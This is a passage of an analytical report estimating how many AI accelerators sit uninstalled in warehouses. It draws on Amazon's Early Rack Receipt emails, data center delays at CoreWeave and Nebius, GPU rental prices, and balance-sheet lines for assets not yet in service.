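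Other details from the meeting make delays at some sites believable. Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive in charge of Amazon's AI infrastructure, said plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that the company was paying to house workers for the two or three years until projects were finished. Amazon also reportedly uses an internal dashboard named "Secured Power at Risk" to track transmission bottlenecks, demands from utilities to cut consumption, and contracts under which it could lose its grid allocation by missing a construction milestone. Amazon can therefore lose power that its planners counted on when they ordered racks.

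Early Rack Receipt goes against Kalyanaraman's stated preference to spend capital as late as possible, so Amazon would probably return to later payment if GPUs became easier to get. That may take a while. In 2023 Kalyanaraman told Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the cloud business would be out of its capacity shortage before 2027, but he now expects demand to exceed supply that year as well.

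### From dollars to racks and GPUs

No public source gives the price Amazon pays for a GB300 rack, but earlier price reports range from $3 million to $4 million. At those prices, $3 billion a month buys 750 to 1,000 racks (54,000 to 72,000 GPUs), and the $5 billion forecast for August would buy 1,250 to 1,667 racks (90,000 to 120,000 GPUs).

The estimate depends a lot on the assumed price per rack. Memory has become more expensive since late 2025, which could raise that price. At $5 million a rack, $3 billion would buy only 600 racks, or 43,200 GPUs. A large customer's discount would lower the price, and at $2.5 million a rack the same sum would buy 1,200 racks, or 86,400 GPUs.

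At $3 billion a month, the deliveries come to $36 billion a year, about a sixth of the $220 billion Amazon expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. A rack needs about 0.2 megawatts including cooling and other overheads, so Amazon would have to find 150 to 200 megawatts of suitable new capacity every month to keep up with these deliveries alone. The research firm Cleanview puts Amazon's operating data centers at 13.9 gigawatts, with another 44 gigawatts in development in 16 US states. A month of GB300 racks would need only 1% to 1.5% of the operating capacity, but most older halls lack the liquid cooling the racks need.

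On the October 29 earnings call, Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 185,000 chips in a 30-day month, or 2.25 million a year. At that rate, Amazon would install about as many accelerators in a year as the Guardian's documents showed at Microsoft in total.

Jassy's figure covers every type of accelerator, including Amazon's own Trainium chips. He reported very strong demand for Trainium, according to the translated transcript published with 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. The forecast GB300 deliveries equal 29% to 39% of the installation rate. If GB300s make up a smaller share than that of the chips Amazon installs, its stock of uninstalled GB300s is growing; otherwise, it is installing them as fast as they arrive. Amazon hasn't published the split.

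He also said that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it. This is good evidence that few of Amazon's installed chips are idle, but it doesn't show how many are in warehouses, because customers can't rent a chip until Amazon has installed it.

### How large Amazon's stored stock could be

The value of the racks Amazon receives each month doesn't show how many it has in storage. If each GB300 rack spent one day in a warehouse, Amazon could receive $3 billion of them every month and never have more than about $100 million worth, or 25 to 33 racks, in storage. Some headlines confused deliveries with stored inventory. Sunil's article describes $5 billion of servers sitting idle in warehouses, but $5 billion was the value of the racks Amazon expected to receive in August, and some of them may have gone into service within weeks.

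The number of chips in storage equals the number arriving each month multiplied by their average wait in months. That average must include racks that go straight to a data center with almost no wait. The table shows this calculation for GB300 racks delivered at a rate of $3 billion a month. The last column applies the same waits to all of Amazon's accelerators, assuming they arrive at the rate Jassy says Amazon installs them.

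| Average wait | Value of GB300 racks waiting | GB300 racks | GB300 GPUs | All accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $3 billion | 750–1,000 | 54,000–72,000 | 185,000 |
| Three months | $9 billion | 2,250–3,000 | 162,000–216,000 | 555,000 |
| Six months | $18 billion | 4,500–6,000 | 324,000–432,000 | 1.1 million |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for the longer waits. The leaked emails are about Nvidia's GB300 racks, which need a lot of power in one place, and there is no evidence that Trainium chips or older GPUs wait as long.

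The dates in the emails also set an upper limit on part of the stock. If deliveries matched the forecast from August through November, Amazon would have received $14 billion of GB300 racks under the new process, or 3,500 to 4,667 racks containing 252,000 to 336,000 GPUs. All of them would still be in storage only if Amazon had installed none in those four months, which is very unlikely given how fast it is installing accelerators. Six months' deliveries could not have accumulated through this process before the end of January 2027. These limits exclude racks that Amazon received in other ways.

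An average wait of one to three months seems a more plausible starting assumption, and it would put 54,000 to 216,000 GB300 GPUs in storage. That range depends entirely on the assumed wait. It would be too high if Amazon's spokesperson is right that the storage is ordinary staging, and too low if a few large sites have been delayed by half a year.

龙 suggests that if every cloud company competing for Nvidia's output behaves like Amazon, warehouses must hold tens of billions of dollars of unused chips. This is an inference without figures from the other companies, whose conditions also differ. Google designs its own TPUs, so it depends less on its place in Nvidia's queue, and a company whose buildings are ready has little reason to take racks early. Amazon's emails therefore can't support an estimate for Google, Meta or Oracle.

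### Early receipt and the owner of a waiting rack

Early Rack Receipt changes who owns a waiting rack, but it may not change how many racks wait. Suppose an assembler finishes a rack on September 1, and the hall meant for it gets power on December 1. The rack spends those three months in a warehouse under either set of terms. Under Amazon's old terms, the assembler would keep the rack until the hall was ready, so it would count as Amazon's stored stock for a few days at most. Under the new terms, Amazon owns it from September, so it counts as Amazon's stored stock for all three months. A count by owner in the autumn of 2026 would therefore have shown more stored chips at Amazon, and longer waiting times, even if its sites had fallen no further behind.

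Amazon's early-receipt process could still raise the real number of waiting racks. Amazon adopted it because a supplier might otherwise give scarce hardware to another buyer, who might have had a powered hall available. In that case, a rack that would have been running is in storage. 龙 doubts this happens often and thinks a competitor would probably have left the rack unused too. Suppliers' behavior may matter more. An assembler that has to finance a finished rack until the customer's site is ready will try not to finish it too soon. When Amazon pays on early receipt, the assembler has no reason to wait, and more racks may be finished before their sites are.

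On October 2 the Financial Times reported that Amazon also wanted to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to a new entity created for the deal, in which it would hold no shares, and then lease them back. 龙 points out that $8 billion is exactly the total value of the rack deliveries Amazon expected for August and September. That looks like a coincidence, because the Financial Times' sources said the chips in the sale were already running in more than ten data centers across five states, so they were not the racks in the warehouses. If the chips cost about as much as GB300s, the deal would move perhaps 144,000 to 192,000 GPUs off Amazon's books and onto another owner's, while the chips themselves stayed in place.

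## Late sites at other buyers, and chips idle for lack of customers

Tesla, CoreWeave and Nebius had fewer places to send racks than Amazon or Microsoft, and each had trouble with a late building between 2023 and 2026. In 2024, some owners of Nvidia's H100 had working chips but too few customers who wanted to rent them.

### Tesla's swap with X

An Nvidia memo from December 2023, quoted by TechSpot, describes redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, the social media company. Elon Musk controlled both companies. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had on order for January and June. After CNBC reported the swap in June 2024, Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they "would have just sat in a warehouse" (Fortune, 2024).

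In a letter to Tesla's board, US Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this contradicted Musk's other statements. In April he had told investors that Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. But the two statements are compatible, because Tesla could have wanted 50,000 more chips by December without having room for them in the spring. Data Center Dynamics quotes Musk as saying that an unfinished extension of Tesla's Texas factory would hold 50,000 H100s.

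The dates in the memo are harder to reconcile with Musk's explanation. Some of the replacement chips were due in January, months before the extension was finished, so either Tesla had room for them or they would have gone into a warehouse too.

If Musk's account is right, Tesla avoided storing the chips because another company could use them sooner. Tesla was running 35,000 H100s in April, so if it had stored all 12,000 new ones, about a quarter of its total would have been in a warehouse. Unrelated companies would find such a swap harder to arrange because they would have to agree on a price and probably get Nvidia's consent.

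### CoreWeave's late campus in Texas

CoreWeave had hardware waiting for a building. Core Scientific is converting a bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas, into a 260-megawatt campus for CoreWeave, which rents the capacity to OpenAI. In early 2025 Core Scientific promised CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of the year, Knuhtsen and colleagues report. That summer, rain and wind stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the work by about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. A satellite image from October 29 showed several buildings without chillers.

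On November 10, CoreWeave told investors that a site was late. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, would not name the developer, but later press reports identified the site as Denton. He said there was plenty of power but a shortage of powered shells, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Nadella had said something similar about Microsoft.

The table shows the effect on CoreWeave's figures. The earlier forecasts come from Fortune (2025) for revenue and Asianet Newsable for capital spending. The results come from CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

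| | Before the delay | As of November 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion | About $5.1 billion |
| 2025 capital spending | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion | $14.9 billion |
| Construction in progress | $4.1 billion (June) | $6.9 billion (September) | $9.4 billion (December) |

The midpoint of the revenue forecast fell by only 3%, and CoreWeave kept the contract's full value because OpenAI agreed to later dates. The spending forecast fell by 40%, but equipment purchases didn't necessarily fall as much, because CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only once it is deployed. Until then, the company records it as construction in progress. The chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said most of the spending cut would show up there instead, because of "infrastructure waiting to be deployed".

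CoreWeave didn't say how much of this infrastructure was chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) provides some evidence, summarizing internal messages obtained by The Information. In November the Denton site had received only "a few racks". By the end of December CoreWeave had installed more than 16,000 GPUs there, including over 2,000 in one day. If each rack held 72 GPUs, CoreWeave installed more than 220 racks in a month or two. Chips take months to make, so most of these must have been finished, or nearly finished, while the building was still late. It isn't clear from the reported messages whether they waited in CoreWeave's warehouses or with the assembler.

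By its next earnings call, CoreWeave had delivered more than 50,000 "Grace Blackwells" to the affected customer, and servers went into service within weeks of CoreWeave getting access to the buildings. "Grace Blackwell" could mean a single GPU or an Nvidia module, which combines one Grace processor with two Blackwell GPUs. CoreWeave probably meant GPUs, since 50,000 modules would contain 100,000 GPUs and need more power than the whole Denton campus is due to have.

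The accounts lead to a similar estimate. Agrawal called the $2.8 billion rise in construction in progress between June and September a direct result of the delay. At $3 million to $4 million a rack, $2.8 billion would buy 700 to 933 racks, or about 50,000 to 67,000 GPUs. The number waiting in September was probably lower, because the $2.8 billion also includes building work and other equipment, and CoreWeave was preparing other sites at the same time.

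Even so, 50,000 GPUs is a useful upper estimate. They would draw 83 to 139 megawatts, depending on whether cooling and other overheads are included. CoreWeave had about 590 megawatts of active power at the end of September. If a single late campus had left all 50,000 waiting at once, 12% to 19% of CoreWeave's hardware, measured by power, could have been in storage for a few months.

Intrator expects such delays to matter less as CoreWeave grows, because each new site will be a smaller part of the total. But construction in progress kept rising after the Denton delay ended, as CoreWeave prepared to open more sites.

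### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius's campus in Vineland, New Jersey, has been delayed longer, but there is less evidence about its chips. DataOne, the developer, was due to deliver the first 25 megawatts by July 2025 and 50 by September. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 megawatts arrived around October and the second in January or February 2026. They attribute the delay first to late deliveries from suppliers, then to cooling and electrical work that took much longer than putting up the building.

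Progress then slowed further. A satellite image from July 12, 2026, showed new chillers on the ground that did not appear to be connected, so Epoch AI (2026) kept its estimate at 50 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 23,000 GB300 GPUs (57,000 H100-equivalents). Scott (2026) reports in the Foreign Policy Journal that Nebius switched on its first block of fuel cells in October at the site, which is meant to reach 300 megawatts. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that delays still affected the company's results in November, although revenue had grown 571%.

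Nebius had enough customers. It had agreed to supply Microsoft from Vineland starting in late 2025, and on its earnings call that autumn it said it had sold all its available capacity.

If Nebius bought GPUs to match the original schedule, those for the first 25 megawatts (about 11,000 GB300s) would have waited around three months. In theory, many more chips could have been waiting later. Epoch AI cites a report that the Microsoft deal covers 100,000 GB300s, 77,000 more than the site could run in July 2026. But Nebius knew many months ahead that the later buildings would be late, so it had time to order fewer chips or delay deliveries. The buildings were certainly short of power or cooling, but it is not known whether many chips were in storage.

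Other suppliers to Microsoft have also fallen behind. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that a Texas site owned by IREN, another GPU cloud, could be weeks or months late. Microsoft cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because of delays at GPU clouds, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). When a GPU cloud buys the chips and rents them to Microsoft, any chips waiting for these sites belong to the GPU cloud, so a survey of the largest technology companies would miss them.

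### The fall in H100 rents in 2024

In 2024 some GPU clouds had working chips but too few customers. That October, Eugene Cheah, co-founder of a company that runs AI models for customers, described the collapse in rental prices in *$2 H100s* (Cheah 2024). He wrote that H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour when they arrived in 2023, and for more than $8 at the peak. By the start of 2024 several providers were charging about $2.85. In August customers bidding for a few GPUs for days or weeks could get them for $1 to $2 an hour each.

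Cheah thinks buyers had ordered too much in 2023. Start-ups that planned to train their own models signed contracts of three to five years, often paying half or more upfront. Some then found it cheaper to adapt a free model such as Meta's Llama 3, because that takes far fewer GPUs. They resold their unused GPU time at whatever price they could get, since they had already paid for it. H100s from delayed 2023 orders arrived around the same time, while the largest AI developers were moving to clusters of their own.

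Cheah estimates that fewer than 50 teams in the world needed more than about 128 H100s to train a model from scratch, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. He also calculates that if an H100 costs $50,000 to buy and set up, and its rental price falls by half over five years, the owner loses money if that price starts below $1.65 an hour and beats the stock market only if it starts above $2.85. Both figures assume that the GPU is rented every hour, which Cheah calls unreasonable, so real owners would need to charge more.

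Nearly all of these chips were installed and powered, so at worst they were idle. They could push rents down only if their owners offered them for use. A few may have been in storage for a time. Cheah suggests that some prepaid hardware was "obsolete on arrival" because the buyer's plans had changed during a wait of six months or more. But a buyer who had paid could still recover some money by installing the chips and renting them out.

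The article has no utilization figures, so it is better evidence of falling prices than of how many chips were unused. Its lowest prices were for small, short rentals, and Cheah expected large clusters with fast networking to keep renting for $2.90 or more. His company also rents GPUs, so it benefits when they are cheap.

The slump doesn't seem to have affected big contracts in 2025. On CoreWeave's cloud, the average H100 price late that year was within 10% of its level at the start of the year, and the average price of the older A100 had risen. One customer renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at within 5% of the original price. These are the seller's own figures, but Cheah's advice not to buy H100s seems to have been too pessimistic for a company with large, long-term customers.

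### Unused data centers in China

The most widely quoted figure for unused AI data centers comes from China. Caiwei Chen reported in *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (MIT Technology Review, March 2025) that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused, citing the Chinese news outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Contractors, project managers and a server company executive also told Chen that new facilities were sitting empty and operators were struggling to stay in business.

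The interviews support the claim that China had built too much of the wrong kind of data center. Many sites were in remote regions with cheap electricity, which suits training, but demand was moving toward running finished models for users who want quick answers.

The 80% is much weaker evidence. It is an upper figure, it covers only new capacity, and the article doesn't explain how it was measured. "Unused" could mean that a cluster had no tenant, that its tenant ran it for a fifth of the day, or that its halls had no servers. A data center with 10,000 GPUs would be 80% unused if all of them were installed but worked only 20% of the time, or if 2,000 were busy and 8,000 were still in crates.

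Most of the Chinese chips in these reports were probably idle, since the operators mainly complained about a lack of customers. Some may never have been switched on. Chips that Chinese companies stockpiled because of export rules are a separate matter.

### High rents while racks were in storage

By 2026 rents were high again. Silicon Data's index of B200 prices was $6.01 per GPU-hour in October, up 40% from a low of $4.29 in January. Amazon was keeping GB300 racks in warehouses at the time. Goldman Sachs trader Rich Privorotsky wrote that month that even old A100s were still earning considerable rents.

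The B200 is faster than the H100, so its price can't be compared directly with Cheah's H100 prices. One B200 equals about 2.3 H100s by peak speed, so $6.01 is about $2.60 per H100-equivalent. That is well above the $1 to $2 of August 2024 but below the $2.85 of January 2024.

GPUs can be expensive to rent even while others sit in crates, because customers rent working computers and a GPU in a crate supplies no computing. Suppose a market has 100,000 powered GPUs and customers want 110,000 at the current price. Rents will rise until demand falls to 100,000. If the owners have another 30,000 GPUs in warehouses but no power for them, rents this month will be about the same as if the warehouses were empty.

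A shortage of powered buildings can both raise rents and leave chips in storage. High rents can also add to the number stored, because they give companies a reason to get chips early and start earning as soon as a hall opens.

But rents can also be high when very few chips are in storage, so high rents alone don't show whether chips are sitting uninstalled. In 2023 H100s rented for more than $8 an hour because buyers were waiting months for Nvidia to deliver them, and with chips that scarce there was much less reason for them to accumulate in warehouses. In October 2026 rents were not far below the B200's record, while at least one large buyer had racks it could not yet plug in.

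Low rents are just as ambiguous. They could mean that powered chips are plentiful and few are stored, as seems to have happened in 2024, or that owners have stopped installing new chips because the rent no longer covers the setup cost.

龙 argues that storing chips in warehouses is keeping rents high by limiting supply. This is plausible, but the timing gives it limited support. The B200 index had already reached its record of $6.11 in March, five months before the large GB300 deliveries described in Amazon's emails. The index also covers only on-demand rental outside the largest clouds, while CoreWeave's big customers sign multi-year contracts.

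The price of new racks might be more informative than rents. If racks became cheaper while rents stayed high, that would suggest buyers had more hardware than places to install it. But large buyers keep their prices confidential, so outsiders would have trouble seeing such a drop.

### What a shortage of customers could add to storage

A future glut could put chips into storage as well as leave them idle, most directly through unsold servers. If orders fell suddenly, assemblers and chipmakers would still finish the hardware already in production, and it would count as their stock until a buyer received it. A GPU cloud that had bought racks without a customer for them might also leave them in crates to avoid the cost of installation.

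Customers can also cancel. Microsoft scaled back its contracts with CoreWeave in early 2025 because of delays at Denton, according to Tiger Brokers' *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*. OpenAI later signed a $12 billion deal to lease servers there, but if demand had been weaker, CoreWeave might have been left with racks and no tenant. In November 2026 Microsoft was again dropping some projects it considered risky and reviewing others linked to IREN, Nebius and Nscale, EconoTimes reports. It had left a British project the month before (Patrizio 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). If any of these companies had already bought racks for a dropped project, it would need another customer, another building or a warehouse.

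Owners could also remove working chips to resell them, though low rents alone are unlikely to cause much of this. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly 11 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip rents for only $1 an hour, an owner who already has the space usually does better to keep renting it out. Removal makes more sense when power is scarce, as in BloombergNEF's idea of swapping old chips for new ones.

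A removed H100 might then spend weeks or months in a warehouse before someone buys it. It would not count as a stored chip, because it has already been installed. An inspector would find it much the same as a new one, and its owner could put it back into service in any suitable hall with power.

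## What company accounts show about hardware not yet in service

CoreWeave's accounts reflected the delay at its Texas campus before anyone reported how many GPUs were involved. Other listed companies also have to state the value of hardware they own but have not started using, which gives an upper limit on how many chips they could have in storage. The limit is loose because companies usually include land, unfinished buildings and power equipment in the same figure.

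### How a server moves through the accounts

Before Nvidia sells the GPUs for a $3.5 million GB300 rack, it records them as inventory at what they cost to make. An assembler such as Dell then buys them and adds them to its own inventory at the price it paid. When a cloud company takes ownership of the finished rack, it records the rack as property and equipment at the full $3.5 million. The company first lists the rack under construction in progress, even if no construction is under way, and moves it to equipment in service once the rack is ready to use.

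A company starts to depreciate a rack, spreading its cost over its useful life, only when the rack enters service. Amazon (2026) assumes a useful life of five to six years for servers and networking equipment. Over five years, depreciation on a $3.5 million rack is about $58,000 a month. After six months in storage, the rack is normally still on the books at $3.5 million, although newer models have made it less competitive.

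Construction in progress is based on what a company owns, so it can include hardware the company hasn't paid for. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, its property and equipment acquired but not yet paid for rose by $10.2 billion in 2025. Buyers normally record a deposit on chips that have not arrived as a prepayment rather than as construction in progress.

Companies use different names for the accounting line that includes hardware not yet in service. Amazon calls it "construction in progress", while Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), calls it "assets not yet in service", which better describes a rack in a warehouse.

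Microsoft's (2025) property table for June 2025 has no separate line for hardware not yet in service. The table divides the full $298.6 billion among land, buildings, leasehold improvements, computer equipment and software, and furniture, so any uninstalled servers must be in one of these five classes, most likely the $132.8 billion of computer equipment and software. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting consultant quoted by GlobeSt (2025), complained that disclosure was not keeping up with demand for information about AI investment.

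### What the companies have reported

The table lists assets not yet in service, followed by total property and equipment after depreciation. A dash means the figure is missing from this comparison, not that it is zero.

| Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $50.6 billion of $171.0 billion (30%) | $78.6 billion of $246.6 billion (32%) | June: $122.8 billion of $321.2 billion (38%) |
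| Amazon | $46.6 billion of $252.7 billion (18%) | $71.7 billion of $357.0 billion (20%) | — |
| Meta | $26.8 billion | Total only: $176.4 billion | March, total only: $194.8 billion |
| Microsoft | — | Total only: $261.1 billion | March, total only: $283.2 billion |
| CoreWeave | — | $9.4 billion | — |
| Oracle | — | — | — |

Alphabet's and Amazon's figures come from their filings, with two exceptions. Alphabet's $50.6 billion comes from GlobeSt, and the total next to it comes from Macrotrends' *Alphabet Property, Plant, and Equipment 2012-2026*. Microsoft's totals come from its *Earnings Release FY26 Q2* (2026) and a later balance sheet (2026). Meta's figures are second-hand. Its totals come from OpenCapital, a data site, and the $26.8 billion comes from iTiger's *For Investors, "Data Center Construction Costs" Are a "Financial Black Box"*.

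iTiger sets these balances beside a figure of $32.1 billion for Microsoft, but that is money Microsoft had committed to construction. It doesn't measure what Microsoft already had, so it doesn't belong in the table.

The percentages also depend on the choice of total. Amazon's $71.7 billion is 20% of its property after depreciation but 13% of the property's original cost. The original-cost total includes old equipment that Amazon has fully depreciated, so the percentages here use the total after depreciation.

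Alphabet's balance of assets not yet in service grew by 56% in the first half of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that hardware was piling up, because Alphabet was also spending much faster. Its capital spending in the second quarter was $44.9 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The balance equaled about ten months of recent capital spending at the end of 2025 and about eleven months in June 2026.

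Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending, not from assets taking longer to enter service. The extra month may also have little to do with chips, because in March Alphabet bought Intersect, a renewable energy developer, with $5.1 billion of property and equipment, some of which was probably unfinished.

Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* lists Amazon's construction in progress as $24.9 billion in 2021, $30.0 billion in 2022 and $28.8 billion in 2023. Those amounts were 14% to 16% of Amazon's property after depreciation, before AI chips were a large part of its spending. Some of the construction was presumably warehouses for its retail business.

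If the share had stayed at 15%, Amazon would have had about $54 billion in construction in progress at the end of 2025, $18 billion less than it reported. The extra $18 billion could be chips, new data centers or both. None of it can come from Early Rack Receipt, the practice of taking ownership of racks earlier, if the August 2026 deliveries were the first under that practice.

### Where the $350 billion comes from

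*AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, 卜's summary of Bryant's October 2026 column, reports the largest published total, nearly $350 billion of assets that AI companies own but have not yet put into service. The summary doesn't name the companies or give the date of their accounts, so the total is unconfirmed.

The total is plausible, though. The most recent figures in the table for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and CoreWeave add up to $231 billion, but Amazon's is from the end of 2025 and Meta's is from the end of 2024. If Amazon's figure grew as fast as Alphabet's in the first half of 2026, that would add about $40 billion. Meta's growth since 2024, plus Oracle and smaller companies, would have to account for the other $79 billion. If the total includes Microsoft, someone probably had to estimate Microsoft's share.

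The $350 billion can't all be chips, whichever companies it covers. At $3 million to $4 million a rack, it would buy 6.3 million to 8.4 million GB300 GPUs, equivalent to 16 million to 21 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 were equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s.

### What else is in the line

Buildings probably account for much of the difference. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, in *Financing the AI Buildout*). About two-thirds of that, roughly $5.5 billion, is computing equipment, and the remaining $2.7 billion or so is real estate and power infrastructure.

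The developer spends the $2.7 billion first. Six months before opening, it might have $2 billion of land, concrete and transformers in construction in progress and no chips. If every rack arrives a month before opening, chips and the equipment around them then make up two-thirds of the balance. For a company with many campuses at different stages, the share will be somewhere between these two cases, but it can't be determined from the balance alone.

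Equipment not yet in service includes networking gear, disks and ordinary servers as well as stored chips. It can also include racks that technicians are testing in a powered hall, because the racks are not yet ready for customers. The recorded cost also includes interest. Alphabet added $628 million of interest to the cost of its assets in the first half of 2026 instead of counting it as an expense.

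Leases make comparisons between companies harder. A company that builds its own data center includes the unfinished building in this line, but a company that rents one usually doesn't record it until the lease begins. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $662 billion of data center leases that had not begun, all off their balance sheets. Microsoft (2025) reported $92.7 billion of leases that had not begun as of June 2025, mostly for data centers.

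Chips could make up much more of construction in progress at a company that rents most of its buildings, such as Oracle, than at a company like Alphabet, which owns many of its data centers. Oracle is a tenant at Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus held up by a gas pipeline, so the unfinished site would probably not appear in Oracle's construction in progress, but any racks the company had bought for the site would.

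Leased hardware can be missing from a company's reported property, as with the chips Microsoft rents from GPU clouds. In June 2026 Alphabet signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, to begin in the third quarter. The filing doesn't specify what the lease covers. Companies can keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet, so if this one is for servers, they may never appear in Alphabet's reported property.

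The line item is close to an upper limit on the stored chips a company owns, but not on all the stored chips meant for its use.

### How much of Alphabet's balance could be chips

Alphabet has the most recent figure, $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service in June 2026. The mix of those assets may be similar to that of the technical infrastructure it already had in service, which its filing shows was about 60% servers and network equipment and 40% data center land, buildings and related assets. The percentages in this table are assumptions, not figures from Alphabet.

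| Assumption | Share that is AI racks | Value | GB300 GPUs the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | $12 billion | 220,000–295,000 |
| Middle | 30% | $37 billion | 660,000–885,000 |
| High | 60% | $74 billion | 1.3–1.8 million |

The low assumption would fit if Alphabet received most of its racks shortly before it needed them, so that buildings and other equipment made up almost all of the balance. The high assumption gives AI racks the same share of the balance that all servers and network equipment have of the infrastructure already in service. That would require racks to wait about as long as a building takes to finish, which is unlikely because they lose value so quickly.

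Alphabet's spending allows a rough check on the middle assumption. From January 2025 to June 2026, it spent about $172 billion on property and equipment, based on the quarterly figures and growth rates in Rijo's article. If 40% went on land and buildings, and none of those buildings had opened by June, they would account for $69 billion of the balance. That would leave $54 billion for servers, network equipment, parts and energy projects. If AI racks made up two-thirds of that, they would be worth $36 billion, very close to the middle assumption.

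This check could be off in either direction. Some of the land and buildings may predate January 2025, which would leave less for equipment, and some of the newer buildings had surely opened, which would leave more. The two-thirds figure is also a guess. Still, the check makes 10% look rather low unless Alphabet's buildings take much longer than 18 months from first payment to opening.

The GPU numbers give only a sense of scale, since many of Alphabet's chips are its own TPUs. Alphabet doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on TPUs, so the same money probably buys more of them. Even the middle figure is an estimate of AI racks not yet in service, including those being installed or tested, so the number in warehouses would be lower.

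### Inventory and orders at the suppliers

Suppliers also hold inventory. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of it in January 2026, according to Epoch AI, but only the $8.8 billion of finished goods could include chips ready to ship.

Server makers hold more chips, but their total inventories are hard to interpret. Dell also sells laptops and Foxconn also assembles iPhones, so a rise in either company's inventory may not come from AI racks. An assembler's inventory also includes GPUs that still need other parts, so even a data center with power could not use them yet.

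Google now sells AI hardware as well as buying it. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, Rijo reports. Alphabet's earnings release doesn't explain the increase, but it describes sales of complete TPU systems as a meaningful contributor to Google Cloud's growth. TPUs and parts for customers are a likely explanation. Alphabet would record a finished TPU system that it plans to sell as inventory, but would record the same system as an asset not yet in service if it were for its own data centers, so anyone counting Alphabet's stored chips would need to look at both lines.

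Purchase commitments are much larger than inventories, but they cover future purchases, including many items that haven't been made yet. Alphabet's commitments came to $707.0 billion in June 2026, mostly for long-term supply agreements that secure future production capacity and run through 2030. They had reached $924.4 billion by September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The total also includes electricity and video rights. Nvidia makes similar commitments for wafers, memory and other parts.

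These orders matter for future storage because a company that has promised to buy hardware through 2030 can't easily cut its deliveries if its buildings are late. An agreement to reserve factory capacity may leave it some choice over products and dates.

### Nvidia's warning about land and power

Nvidia warned in its financial results that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its future performance. Customers with nowhere to install the racks they already own may eventually order fewer.

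The warning alone is weak evidence of a backlog, because listed companies must disclose risks that might affect them, and their lists are long. The warning also doesn't show that customers are storing chips now. If customers expected delays and postponed their orders, a shortage of buildings could reduce Nvidia's sales without adding to the number of chips in storage.

Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee of OpenAI's lease obligations is more persuasive evidence. It supports construction by SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. SB Energy has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of computing projects, but only a fraction is under construction and none of its data centers is operating, according to Bryant. Alphabet has made $98.5 billion of similar promises, covering other companies' data centers and power equipment. Both companies sell AI chips and evidently think it worth taking large financial risks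 to get more places to put them.

### Why supplier and buyer stocks can't simply be added

Adding Nvidia's inventory, the server makers' inventories and the buyers' construction in progress does not give a reliable total for the world's unused chips, because the published figures have different dates and use different prices. The sum could work in principle, since each chip has only one owner on any one day.

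Adding the published balances of companies whose quarters end on different dates can count the same hardware twice or miss it. Suppose a server maker has a finished rack in its inventory when its quarter ends on July 31, and sells it to a cloud company on August 20. If the rack is still in a warehouse when the cloud company's quarter ends on September 30, both balances include it. If the server maker's quarter instead ends on October 31 and the sale takes place on October 10, neither balance includes the rack.

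Ownership terms can also change between reporting periods, as they did when Amazon adopted Early Rack Receipt. Adding the suppliers' old figures to Amazon's new ones would overstate the number of stored racks. Some contracts let a supplier record a sale while the goods stay in its own warehouse, so a rack's location doesn't necessarily show who owns it.

Prices cause a larger error. Nvidia's $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost, would be nearly 1.4 million B200s if it contained nothing else. The same dollar amount of GB300 racks in a cloud company's accounts would be only 158,000 to 211,000 GPUs. A dollar of Nvidia's inventory could therefore represent six to nine times as many GPUs as a dollar of a buyer's racks.

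## Comparing chips sold with the power available to run them

If suppliers have delivered more chips than the world's AI data centers can power, the extra chips must be switched off, and many are probably in warehouses. Company accounts mix chips with land and buildings, but this comparison needs only three numbers: the rated power of all the chips delivered, the extra power their servers and cooling use, and the power available at AI data centers.

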